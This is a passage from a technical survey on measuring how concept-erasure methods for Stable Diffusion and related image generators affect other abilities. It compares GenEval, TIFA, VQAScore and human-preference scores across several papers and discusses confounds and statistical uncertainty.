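A second 2026 paper, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues), got different GenEval results for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. In it, 39.7% of the model's two-object pictures were correct, compared with 35.1% in the study by Koma and colleagues. The table also includes the scores from GenEval's creators.

| Task | Ghosh and colleagues | Koma and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
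|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98% | 92.5% | 97.8% |
| Two objects | 36% | 35.1% | 39.7% |
| Counting | 35% | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Colours | 73% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Position | 1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Attribute binding | 7% | not reported | 5.8% |

The two-object scores in the 2026 papers differ by 4.5 points, which is more than ACE and SPM lost on this task (0.8 and 2.8 points) and over half of what UCE lost. Taken alone, this difference could be due to chance, because it is only 1.3 standard errors.

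The single-object scores suggest that something else differs too. Of 320 pictures, 296 passed for Koma and colleagues' base model and 313 for Kumar and colleagues', a gap of about three standard errors on the easiest task in the benchmark. Possible causes include the sampling program, the number of drawing steps, the guidance strength and the version of the detector. Kumar and colleagues used the DDIM sampler with 50 steps and a guidance strength of 7.5, while Ghosh and colleagues left each model at its default settings. A safety checker left on could also lower a score by turning some harmless pictures black. Whatever the cause, it could affect harder tasks as well.

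Base scores differ between papers, so it is risky to compare an erased model's score from one paper with the base score from another. On two-object prompts, RECE scored 27.0% in Kumar and colleagues' test and UCE scored 26.8% in Koma and colleagues' test. These scores are nearly equal, but RECE's was 12.6 points below the base model in the same test, while UCE's was 8.3 points below.

For position, the choice of base score can reverse the result. Eight correct pictures out of 400 is 38.5% below Koma and colleagues' base score but twice the score Ghosh and colleagues report. Testing more erasure methods doesn't solve this, because all twelve comparisons in Koma and colleagues' study use the same 13 correct base pictures. If that number was high by chance, every method's loss looks too large, as does the average loss.

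Overall scores can also mislead when papers average different sets of tasks. Koma and colleagues' average of 45.9% for the base model leaves out attribute binding, one of the hardest tasks, whereas Kumar and colleagues' 42.1% covers all six. On the five tasks that both papers report, Kumar and colleagues' base model averages about 49%, which is higher than Koma and colleagues' 45.9%.

### Erasing nudity with a reward

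SafeDiffusion-R1 removes nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by reinforcement learning. The model draws pictures, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. The method uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of pictures for each prompt, 16 in the main experiments. It compares each picture's reward $r_k$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

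$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s}$$

Training makes pictures like that one more likely when $A_k$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Because each group is judged against its own average, prompts with unusually large rewards do not dominate.

The reward comes from HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human choices between pictures. HPSv2 turns the picture and the prompt into vectors $z_I$ and $z_T$ of length one. For a harmless prompt, the reward is their cosine similarity. For an unsafe prompt, the method first shifts the prompt's vector towards safety:

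$$z_T' = \frac{z_T + \alpha v_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v_{\text{safe}}\rVert}, \qquad r = z_I \cdot z_T'$$

The direction $v_{\text{safe}}$ points from the average vector of a few unsafe phrases, such as "pornographic material", to that of a few safe ones, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo". Kumar and colleagues call these phrases anchors and set the strength $\alpha$ to 0.5. The image generator still receives the original prompt, but the reward is highest when the picture matches the safer version.

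Kumar and colleagues trained on about 1,900 nudity prompts written by the chatbot Grok. For the main version, they added more than 7,100 prompts about counting, position and attributes in the style of GenEval. Harmless prompts keep the ordinary reward, so this version is trained on composition as well as on avoiding nudity. Its GenEval score rose from 42.1% to 47.8%.

| Task | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | RECE | Safe Latent Diffusion | SafeDiffusion-R1, nudity prompts only | SafeDiffusion-R1, with GenEval-like prompts |
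|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 97.8% | 94.7% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| Two objects | 39.7% | 27.0% | 38.6% | 43.9% | 61.4% |
| Counting | 31.6% | 29.7% | 34.4% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| Colours | 74.7% | 71.0% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| Position | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| Attribute binding | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| Overall | 42.1% | 38.4% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 47.8% |

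The standard error of a difference between two overall scores is about 1.1 points. RECE's loss and the rise to 47.8% are much larger than chance would likely produce, while Safe Latent Diffusion's score is effectively unchanged. The rise to 44.1% with nudity prompts only is 1.9 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

Almost all of the rise to 47.8% comes from the three tasks that involve two different objects. Counting did not improve, although the added prompts included some for counting. HPSv2 may not penalise a wrong number of objects strongly enough for the model to learn to count.

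### Does a higher score mean that erasure did no harm?

The rise to 47.8% shows that the finished model handles GenEval's kind of prompt better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 does. For someone who only wants a safe model that can draw two objects, that may be enough. It does not show that removing nudity left composition intact, because the score combines two effects:

$$\text{observed change} = \text{effect of erasure} + \text{effect of practice}$$

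If erasure lowered the GenEval score by five points and training on compositional prompts raised it by eleven, the score would still rise by six. To separate the two effects, researchers could train Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same reward on the 7,100 compositional prompts, without the nudity prompts. The difference between that model's score and SafeDiffusion-R1's would measure the effect of erasure. Kumar and colleagues' GenEval comparison includes no such model.

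The version trained only on nudity prompts is better evidence of preservation, even though its score is lower, because its training included no GenEval-like prompts. The 95% interval for its change runs from about −0.1 to +4.2 points, so a large loss on this benchmark is unlikely. However, the paper's main nudity results come from the version with the added prompts. That version reduced the number of exposed body parts detected in I2P pictures from 646 to 31, and the nudity-only version may not have erased as much.

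The abstract also combines results from different versions. It reports 15 detected body parts and an 18% rate of inappropriate pictures across seven kinds of harm. The 15 detections came from a version that defines the safety direction with unsafe phrases alone, and 33% of that version's pictures were inappropriate. The version with the 18% rate had 31 detections.

Training on GenEval-like prompts can teach a model real skill. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated the added prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed any that appear in the test, including versions with the two objects in reverse order. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model, with a reward based on GenEval's scoring rules, and its score rose from 63% to 95%. The experiment involved no erasure, so it shows the effect of training alone.

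Some of the improvement carried over to less familiar prompts:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, 20 kinds of object left out of training | 64% | 90% |
| Counting five or six objects, after practice with two to four | 13% | 48% |
| T2I-CompBench++, 2D position | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| T2I-CompBench++, counting | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

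The model had clearly learned more than a fixed set of answers. But the gains varied, and texture, which GenEval does not test, did not improve. An erased model with a higher GenEval score could likewise have become worse at things the added prompts did not cover.

Liu and colleagues also show that a model can score well on GenEval even when its image quality has dropped. They trained a second model without the KL penalty, a term that keeps the new model close to the original. It also reached 95%, but its score on DeQA, an automatic rating of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. The model trained with the penalty scored 4.01. SafeDiffusion-R1 also uses a KL penalty, which should limit this kind of quality loss.

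Training on compositional prompts does not guarantee a good GenEval score either. One SafeDiffusion-R1 run was trained on the same kind of prompts but fell to 10.8%. A model that passed every single-object prompt and failed everything else would score 16.7%, so this run had lost much of even the simplest skill. It differed in using a wider range of safety phrases, written by ChatGPT, as its anchors. The paper does not establish why these phrases did so much harm, and its appendix links the longer list of phrases to a different run.

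That other run had the highest GenEval score, 48.8%. Kumar and colleagues trained it on more than 30,000 prompts about harassment, shocking content, nudity and other harms, apparently without the GenEval-like prompts. If so, training on prompts that resemble the test cannot fully explain the higher scores. Training with a preference reward on a large and varied set of prompts may improve composition by itself. This would make the method more attractive, but we still wouldn't know how much erasure itself harms composition.

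### Other erasure methods that train on a reward

Two other methods use CLIP in the reward instead of a human-preference model or GenEval's rules. *FlowErase-RL* rewards pictures that match prompts from a retain set, partly drawn from COCO, and then measures preservation by CLIP score on COCO captions. For FLUX.1 schnell, the score rose from 31.33 to 32.57 after nudity erasure. This is weak evidence of preservation, because training optimised nearly the same quantity. When FlowErase-RL erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score fell from 33.11 to 28.35, so a reward for matching prompts does not always prevent a loss.

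*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) combines a reward from a nudity classifier with a reward for matching a harmless description. To compute the matching reward, an image-captioning program describes each picture, a filter removes words such as "nude", and CLIP compares the picture with the remaining text. With the classifier's reward alone, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.05 after 10 rounds of training to 29.84 after 50. With the matching reward alone, it stayed near 31.0, but somewhat more nudity remained. The matching reward evidently helps, though CLIP supplies both the reward and the test. GenEval would be a more independent test of both methods, since neither trains on its prompts or scoring rules. *EraseFlow* (2025) avoids reward models on the grounds that they can make training unstable.

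GenEval 2 may soon have the same problem. *PE-OPSD* (2026), a method for improving generators rather than erasing concepts, trains on 20,000 official GenEval 2 training prompts and the GenEval-like prompts from Flow-GRPO, then tests on both benchmarks. If an erasure method were trained and tested this way, researchers would need prompts with other objects and sentence patterns to check what it preserved. T2I-CompBench++ could supply them, provided the method had not trained on that benchmark's own training prompts.

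## What can questions about each image reveal?

A question-answering metric can score almost any prompt, because a language model writes questions for each one, whereas GenEval can score only prompts about objects that its detector recognises. Each lost point comes from a particular question, such as "Is there a tiger?", so researchers can trace what went wrong. Several groups have applied these metrics to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with concepts erased. They agree that UCE does less harm than MACE, but their results for AdvUnlearn differ widely.

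### From a prompt to a score

TIFA, which appeared in 2023, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and writes questions about the picture, together with the answers that a correct picture should produce.
2. A VQA model answers each question from the picture.
3. The program counts how many answers match the expected ones.

For a picture $I$ and $n$ questions $q_i$ with expected answers $a_i$,

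$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{VQA}(I, q_i) = a_i\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

One prompt in EraseBench describes "a tiger perched on a rocky outcrop", with mountains around it and a blue sky. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with MACE, the model still drew parts of this scene but left out the animal. The table shows questions that a language model might write for the prompt. The questions and answers are illustrative.

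| Question | Makes sense only if the picture has | Base model | Erased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a tiger? | | yes | no |
| Is there a rocky outcrop? | | yes | yes |
| Is the tiger on the outcrop? | a tiger and an outcrop | yes | yes (an error) |
| Are there mountains? | | yes | yes |
| Is there a sky? | | yes | yes |
| Is the sky blue? | a sky | yes | yes |

The third answer for the erased model is wrong, perhaps because the VQA model mistook a boulder for the tiger. TIFA still gives credit for it, so the picture scores 5/6, or 0.83. The Davidsonian Scene Graph, a later metric, records which questions depend on others. If the answer to "Is there a tiger?" is no, the program skips the question about the tiger's position, so a mistaken "yes" earns no credit. Counting the skipped question as failed gives 4/6, or 0.67.

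Gecko (2024) also uses a language model to write the questions and a VQA model to answer them, but it does more to ensure that the questions cover every important word in the prompt.

VQAScore replaces the list with a single question, roughly "Does this figure show [the prompt]? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the VQA model assigns to "yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{"yes"} \mid I, \text{question})$$

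For the picture without a tiger, this probability might be 0.1. VQAScore therefore gives a lower score than TIFA to a model that draws most of a scene but leaves out its subject. It also doesn't show which part of the prompt the model missed.

The length of the prompt affects TIFA and Gecko scores. An image with no tiger fails one or two of the six questions here, but it would fail all of them if the prompt were just "a tiger". Two studies can therefore report different losses for the same damage if one uses longer prompts.

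### EraseBench

EraseBench covers four ways in which a harmless concept can be related to the target:

- The two look alike, as a tiger looks like a cat.
- Two artists have similar styles, as Cézanne and Van Gogh do.
- The two belong to the same wider category, as a guppy and a goldfish do.
- The two form a familiar pair, as the sun and the moon do.

Amara and colleagues used language models and the category tree of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to propose groups of related concepts. People then removed the concepts that existing generators could not draw well. Gemini Flash, a language model from Google, wrote the prompts, which range from "a tiger" to descriptions of whole scenes. Each concept has more than ten prompts, and each prompt produces ten pictures with different random seeds.

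The Gecko test covers a small part of this material. It uses three erasure methods and four targets (cat, goat, goldfish and Van Gogh), with 6,246 prompt-picture pairs. Gemini 1.5 wrote the questions and answered them. The last column covers only "Is there a …?" questions, on prompts about things that look like the target.

| Model | Prompts with the target | Prompts without the target | Change without the target | Object present |
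|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.1 | 77.6 | | 89.0% |
| UCE | 57.6 | 74.3 | −3.4 | 80.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 43.1 | 68.6 | −9.0 | 83.1% |
| MACE | 38.2 | 67.9 | −9.8 | 67.1% |

All three methods made the model worse at prompts that do not mention the target. Each loss was significant at the 1% level in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares matched pairs of scores. The gap between AdvUnlearn and MACE is 0.7 points, less than its standard error of about 1.3, so these scores do not show which does more harm overall.

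The object-presence questions suggest that MACE and AdvUnlearn do different kinds of harm. On these questions, MACE lost 21.9 points, UCE 8.7 and AdvUnlearn only 5.9. Most of AdvUnlearn's overall loss must therefore come from elsewhere, possibly from questions about colours and positions or from the prompts about fish and painters. A breakdown of every question type for every target would show which, but Amara and colleagues give one only for object presence.

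They also used CLIP as a classifier to check whether erased models still drew lookalikes, this time across ten groups of concepts. The share of correct pictures fell from 85.0% to 82.7% for UCE, 66.4% for MACE and 64.3% for AdvUnlearn. Both tests show that MACE seriously damages lookalikes, but only the CLIP test shows this for AdvUnlearn. This could be because the CLIP test covers more targets, or because it checks only for the lookalike itself, while the questions also cover things like outcrops.

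Scores for prompts that include the target are harder to interpret. Successfully erasing cats should lower the score for "a cat playing in a pile of autumn leaves", because the cat should be missing. But the leaves should remain, and a single score does not show whether the model lost the cat, the leaves or both.

### Does the rest of the prompt survive?

Moon and colleagues address this problem with a test they call selective alignment. A language model lists the physical things in a prompt, except the target, and writes a question about whether each one is in the picture. For a prompt that describes the video-game character Sonic in sunglasses on a rock, with a lake and a fish nearby, the questions cover the sunglasses, rock, lake and fish. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Since no question mentions Sonic, a model that still draws him doesn't directly raise its score by doing so.

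The test uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1,000 prompts for each target. It leaves out nudity and violence because those concepts tend to influence the whole prompt, not just one part of it.

| Model | Celebrities | Artists' styles | Characters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.555 | 0.570 | 0.566 | 0.564 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.587 | 0.602 | 0.613 | 0.601 |
| UCE | 0.576 | 0.601 | 0.553 | 0.577 |
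| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.576 | 0.558 | 0.573 | 0.569 |
| MACE | 0.544 | 0.560 | 0.594 | 0.566 |
| ESD | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.482 | 0.516 | 0.525 | 0.508 |
| Receler | 0.470 | 0.506 | 0.514 | 0.497 |

Four of the seven erased models score above the base model, although MACE's lead is negligible. Moon and colleagues suggest that the base model scores lower than these because it has to fit Sonic into the picture along with the sunglasses, rock, lake and fish, and Stable Diffusion often leaves things out of crowded scenes. An erased model that no longer draws Sonic has fewer things to fit in.

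Some results fit this explanation. UCE reduced the share of pictures showing celebrities from 62.8% to 0.1%, and its score for the rest of the prompt rose from 0.555 to 0.576. Ablating Concepts left celebrities in 2.2% of pictures and scored even higher. But Receler left them in only 0.8% and had the lowest score in the table. Removing the target may free some of the model's capacity, but if the method also damages the model, the score can still fall.

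This makes the base model's score a poor standard for judging the damage. Suppose that dropping the target raises the score by 0.05 and the method's damage lowers it by 0.04. The erased model would then score 0.01 above the base model despite the damage. A fairer comparison would give the base model the same prompts with a neutral substitute for the target. Ablating Concepts, for example, trains the model to treat a celebrity as a "middle aged man" or "middle aged woman", and the base model could draw from prompts that use those phrases. The difference between the two scores would then be closer to the damage from erasure.

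The questions also check only whether things are present. One prompt in the style of Cézanne asks for a cracked ceramic jug and a worn leather book. A picture with a new glass jug and a paperback could earn full credit for both, so selective alignment provides little evidence about attribute binding.

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 300 prompts for objects in the style of Van Gogh. Its erasure method, TRuST, repeatedly finds the cross-attention weights that most affect the match between the target and the picture, and trains only those. Erasure lowered the score for Van Gogh's style from 0.883 to 0.183 and the score for the other things in the prompts from 0.933 to 0.817. The second loss was mostly in flowers, trees and other natural subjects, which Van Gogh often painted.

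The base model scored much higher here than in the test by Moon and colleagues, probably because these prompts were simpler. If so, dropping the target would have helped less, and the damage would have been easier to see.

### TIFA scores on ordinary captions

Most papers that use TIFA apply it to COCO captions, which have little to do with the erased concept. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten nudity-erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 1,000 COCO samples. It also reports the share of I2P prompts that still produced nudity.

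| Model | Nudity on I2P | TIFA |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.8% | 0.803 |
| Ablating Concepts | 17.8% | 0.805 |
| UCE | 10.3% | 0.805 |
| SDID | 27.0% | 0.802 |
| SAFREE | 3.4% | 0.790 |
| RECE | 6.4% | 0.787 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 14.2% | 0.782 |
| Selective Amnesia | 6.2% | 0.776 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 13.1% | 0.766 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 11.5% | 0.720 |
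| MACE | 2.3% | 0.711 |

Two of the three methods with no real loss on TIFA did not reduce nudity on I2P. Ablating Concepts left it unchanged, and SDID, which steers generation along a learned direction, produced more of it than the base model. Their high TIFA scores are therefore weak evidence that erasure can work without damaging a model's other abilities.

SAFREE has a better balance, losing only 0.013 on TIFA while reducing nudity to 3.4%. It leaves out each word in turn and measures how far the rest of the prompt is from a set of unsafe terms. If leaving out a word increases this distance by clearly more than average, SAFREE removes the unsafe part of that word's embedding. Few words in an ordinary caption should meet this condition, which may explain the small loss on TIFA.

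As in Chen and colleagues' tests, the stronger settings of Safe Latent Diffusion did more harm. Going from the medium to the maximum setting reduced nudity on I2P by only 2.7 percentage points but lowered TIFA by 0.062. The stronger settings did, however, resist attacks better.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. If the TIFA scores of single pictures have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is about 0.008 for an average over 1,000 pictures and about 0.011 for the difference between two such averages. On that assumption, MACE's loss of 0.092 is far too large to be due to chance, but the losses of SAFREE and RECE could be.

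Yoon and colleagues also applied SAFREE to newer generators. TIFA scores fell from 0.705 to 0.697 on Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.884 to 0.872 on Stable Diffusion 3, about as much as on version 1.4. The unmodified Stable Diffusion XL scores lower here than version 1.4 does in the main table, although it scores higher on GenEval. The two sets of TIFA scores may come from different settings, so only comparisons within a set are reliable.

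### The same scores in a second paper

Mansi and colleagues give a longer table of TIFA scores, in which the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, scores 0.813. Two versions of TRuST score 0.811 and 0.808, which would mean almost no loss. But ten other rows have the same scores, to three decimal places, as in the *SAFREE* paper, which used version 1.4. New measurements on a different base model would be unlikely to match so closely, so these rows do not count as a second test.

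The mismatch also makes these methods look worse. UCE's score of 0.805 is slightly above the base score of 0.803 in the original table but 0.008 below the base score in the new table.

Another test in the same paper shows how unstable TIFA can be. Mansi and colleagues ran one version of TRuST in three number formats, which differ in how precisely they store the model's numbers. TIFA was 0.837 in the most precise format and 0.797 in one of the less precise ones, while the CLIP score barely changed (0.304 and 0.303). The 0.04 gap in TIFA is larger than the losses of most methods in the table. It probably reflects noise in the test more than a real change in skill, so a TIFA difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods is weak evidence of a real difference.

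The paper also uses TIFA to check a narrower kind of erasure, which removes a combination of concepts but keeps its parts. After TRuST erased "Boy holding a Gun", prompts for a boy alone or a gun alone still scored 1.0. These prompts are easy to pass because they require only one thing to be present. Longer prompts with a boy in another scene would be a harder test.

### VQAScore on the same kind of captions

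*Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the region of a picture where nudity is forming and steers only that region away from it. On 1,000 COCO prompts, the method had a VQAScore of 0.72, compared with 0.70 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.71 for SPM.

The next table compares losses on VQAScore and TIFA for the other methods with results on both. Each loss is a percentage of the base model's score in the same paper.

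| Method | VQAScore | Change in VQAScore | Change in TIFA | Source of TIFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDID | 0.73 | +4% | 0% | Yoon and colleagues |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 0.70 | 0% | −3% | Yoon and colleagues |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.67 | −4% | −3% | Yoon and colleagues |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 0.64 | −9% | −5% | Yoon and colleagues |
| MACE | 0.59 | −16% | −11% | Yoon and colleagues |
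| ESD | 0.63 | −10% | −1% | Mansi and colleagues |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.54 | −23% | −2% | Mansi and colleagues |
| SalUn | 0.42 | −40% | −10% | Mansi and colleagues |

VQAScore and TIFA rank the first five methods in the same order, even though different groups ran the tests with different scorers. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects real differences between the erased models.

The last three rows do not fit this pattern. AdvUnlearn lost more than MACE on VQAScore but hardly anything on TIFA. Scoring could explain part of the gap, since TIFA gives partial credit and VQAScore uses a single question about the whole prompt, but MACE's losses on the same two metrics are much closer. The two studies may also have tested different copies of AdvUnlearn. Mansi and colleagues report that theirs produced nudity on 26% of I2P prompts, compared with 17.9% for their base model, so either that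 copy did not work properly or the figure is a misprint. Li and colleagues used the official version and found only 10 exposed body parts in its I2P pictures, compared with 1,070 for the base model. Their VQAScore result is therefore the better guide to how AdvUnlearn affects images from ordinary prompts, and it agrees with the large loss that Koma and colleagues found on T2I-CompBench++.

The VQAScore results also suggest that stronger erasure reduces skill more. SalUn left no exposed body parts in the I2P pictures and had the lowest VQAScore. AdvUnlearn, MACE and ESD came next in both respects. Across all twelve erased versions, the rank correlation between remaining nudity and VQAScore is about 0.64. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation this far from zero only about one time in forty. This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the correlation of 0.35 in Koma and colleagues'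 data, although three of the twelve versions are the same method, Safe Latent Diffusion, at different settings. Detect-and-Guide is the main exception, with 86 exposed body parts and no loss on VQAScore.

### Questions about unsafe prompts

An unsafe prompt usually contains harmless details too, and a useful erased model should still draw them. Li and colleagues measure this by putting "Safe Generation:" in front of each I2P prompt before using the VQA model to check whether the picture matches. Detect-and-Guide came second on this measure. The approach relies on the VQA model interpreting "safe" correctly and ignoring the unsafe part of the prompt. Otherwise, a picture with nudity could score well because it matches the original words.

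Han and Li state the condition explicitly when evaluating their method, ForceForget. Their question is "Does this figure show Safe Content without Nudity:" followed by the prompt, and the score is again the probability of "yes". This wording reduces the ambiguity but combines two requirements in one answer, so a low score could mean either that the picture contains nudity or that it leaves out the harmless details. The question also contradicts itself when the prompt asks for nudity outright. Separate questions about each harmless detail, as in selective alignment, would show which requirement failed.

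### How often is the judging model wrong?

Every score in this section depends on a VQA model that makes mistakes. Amara and colleagues inspected some of the questions, answers and pictures by hand. They concluded that missing concepts or poor pictures caused the lower scores, not irrelevant patterns that misled the VQA model, but they give no error rate. In a separate study, people who compared pictures from the base and erased models also favoured the base model.

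Moon and colleagues measured errors for a related task. Their benchmark uses a vision-language model, InternVL2.5, to decide whether a target such as Mickey Mouse appears in a picture. They tested it on pictures with known labels:

| Targets | Model | Target present, model finds it | Target absent, model reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney characters | InternVL2.5 | 83.2% | 1.5% |
| Disney characters | Qwen2.5-VL | 85.1% | 0.5% |
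| Artistic styles | InternVL2.5 | 82.5% | 4.7% |
| Artistic styles | Qwen2.5-VL | 76.1% | 9.9% |

This check concerns the detector for targets, which also sees three reference pictures, and not the questions about sunglasses and lakes. It still gives an idea of how errors affect a score. If the VQA model finds an object that is present with probability $s$, and reports an absent one with probability $f$, then

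$$\text{observed share} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the true share of objects present. With InternVL2.5's rates for Disney characters, an observed score of 0.564 would correspond to a true share of about 0.67. If the error rates are the same for both models, the gap between them shrinks by about a fifth but keeps its direction. Moon and colleagues make a similar argument for their benchmark, saying that scores from large models may be imperfect in absolute terms but still capture relative differences.

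The argument fails if erasure changes the error rates. If an erased model drew the same objects but made them blurrier, and $s$ dropped from 0.83 to 0.78 as a result, the observed score would fall by 3.4 points at a true share of 0.67, even though no object was missing. UCE's loss on Gecko is the same size, so it could reflect poorer drawing as well as missing content. Amara and colleagues did find more visible distortions after erasure.

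The results also depend on the choice of VQA model. InternVL2.5 found Mickey Mouse in 90% of the pictures that showed him, and Qwen2.5-VL in only 69%. For Impressionist paintings the figures were 93% and 62%, but for the Japanese style ukiyo-e, Qwen2.5-VL did better. Running the same questions through two VQA models would show whether a ranking of erasure methods depends on which model is used.

Selective alignment is also weak because the expected answer is always "yes". A VQA model that tends to answer "yes" would raise every score and hide missing objects. Researchers could detect this by adding questions about things the prompt doesn't mention, where the right answer is usually "no". They could also have people answer the same questions for a sample of images from the base model and each erased model. Those answers would give separate estimates of $s$ and $f$ for each model, which would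 show how much of a loss comes from the judge.

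## What do models of human preference say about erased generators?

A preference model, also called a reward model, scores a picture by how much people would probably like it as a response to its prompt. On ordinary captions, these scores usually fall only slightly when an erasure method removes a celebrity, a painter's style or a cartoon character. They can fall much further when it removes unsafe content. UCE looks harmless in one study and damaging in another, most likely because the two studies erased different numbers of keywords.

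### How human choices become a score

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 began as models that relate pictures to text and were then trained on human choices between pictures.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, took real users' prompts from a public collection, with four to nine generated pictures for each. Trained annotators rated every picture for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the pictures from best to worst. This gave 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. For a prompt $T$, a preferred picture $x_i$ and a less preferred picture $x_j$, training lowers the loss

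$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(f(T,x_i) - f(T,x_j)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $f$ is the score. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred picture scores 1 point higher, the model puts the chance of that choice at 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

PickScore comes from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, who built a web app that shows people two pictures for a prompt they have written. The user picks one or declares a tie, and a new picture replaces the rejected one. The training set has 583,747 of these judgements from 4,375 people. The score $s$ is the product of CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture, multiplied by a learned constant. The loss is

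$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i\left(\log p_i - \log \hat p_i\right), \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

with $p = (1, 0)$ if the user chose the first picture and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. Without ties, this is the same as ImageReward's loss. A tie pulls the two scores together.

HPSv2 is also a version of CLIP. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), its training data contain 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of pictures.

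### What a score of 0 or −1 means

Both losses depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would change neither loss. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that a picture is half right, and a negative score doesn't mean that it fails its prompt. THUDM, the group that released *ImageReward*, describes the scores on the model's code page as roughly normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On that scale, a typical picture scores 0, and a picture that scores −1 is worse than about 84% of pictures. In the page's example, four pictures for one prompt, a painting of an ocean with clouds and birds, score 0.58, 0.27, −1.41 and −2.03.

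Scores also depend on the prompts and the picture size. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.134 on real users' prompts in Xu and colleagues' tests, but −0.086 on COCO captions with pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. An erased model's score is therefore informative only when compared with the base model's score on the same test.

Preference models are not very accurate at predicting which of two pictures people will prefer. ImageReward picked the same picture as the annotators in 65.1% of pairs, compared with 54.8% for the CLIP score and 50% for chance. However, two annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time, so there was little room to do better. Averages over many pictures are more reliable. When Xu and colleagues ranked six generators on users' prompts, ImageReward's average scores put them in the same order as people did.

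### Seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Moon and colleagues used ImageReward and PickScore to evaluate seven erasure methods. The 33 target concepts were ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). For methods that need training, they made a separate erased model for each celebrity, style and character, but a single model for all the unsafe content. Each model generated images for 30,000 COCO captions. The table gives the average ImageReward score for each category of target.

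| Model | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Unsafe content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| UCE | 0.211 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.190 | 0.193 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.102 | 0.161 | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.127 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.059 | 0.051 | 0.089 | 0.107 | 0.077 |
| Receler | 0.053 | 0.012 | 0.026 | −0.066 | 0.006 |
| ESD | −0.014 | −0.017 | −0.011 | −0.284 | −0.082 |
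| Selective Amnesia | −0.197 | −0.281 | −0.028 | −0.781 | −0.322 |
| MACE | 0.010 | 0.022 | −0.007 | −1.403 | −0.345 |

MACE has the worst average, −0.345, only because of unsafe content. The last column gives each category equal weight, so one model for unsafe content counts as much as ten models for celebrities. If all 31 of MACE's models counted equally, its average would be about −0.04, and Selective Amnesia would be last with −0.19. The −0.345 average therefore greatly overstates the likely damage from removing a celebrity or a character with MACE.

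UCE's lead of 0.02 over the base model is too small to matter, as it corresponds to people choosing UCE's picture about 50.5% of the time. The lead may still be more than chance. If the scores of single pictures have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between two averages over 30,000 pictures is about 0.008.

Receler's scores for SpongeBob and Stitch look like a copying error. They match Selective Amnesia's scores almost exactly on both preference models and are far from Receler's PickScore values for other characters. Without these two results, Receler's average for characters would be 0.047 instead of 0.026.

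### Does PickScore agree?

The next table compares the two preference models on the versions with unsafe content erased. Each percentage is $\sigma$ of the base model's average score minus the erased model's, and estimates how often people would prefer the base model's picture.

| Model | ImageReward | Base preferred | PickScore | Base preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.172 | | 21.475 | |
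| UCE | 0.190 | 50% | 21.304 | 54% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.116 | 51% | 21.276 | 55% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.107 | 52% | 21.489 | 50% |
| Receler | −0.066 | 56% | 21.264 | 55% |
| ESD | −0.284 | 61% | 20.913 | 64% |
| Selective Amnesia | −0.781 | 72% | 19.539 | 87% |
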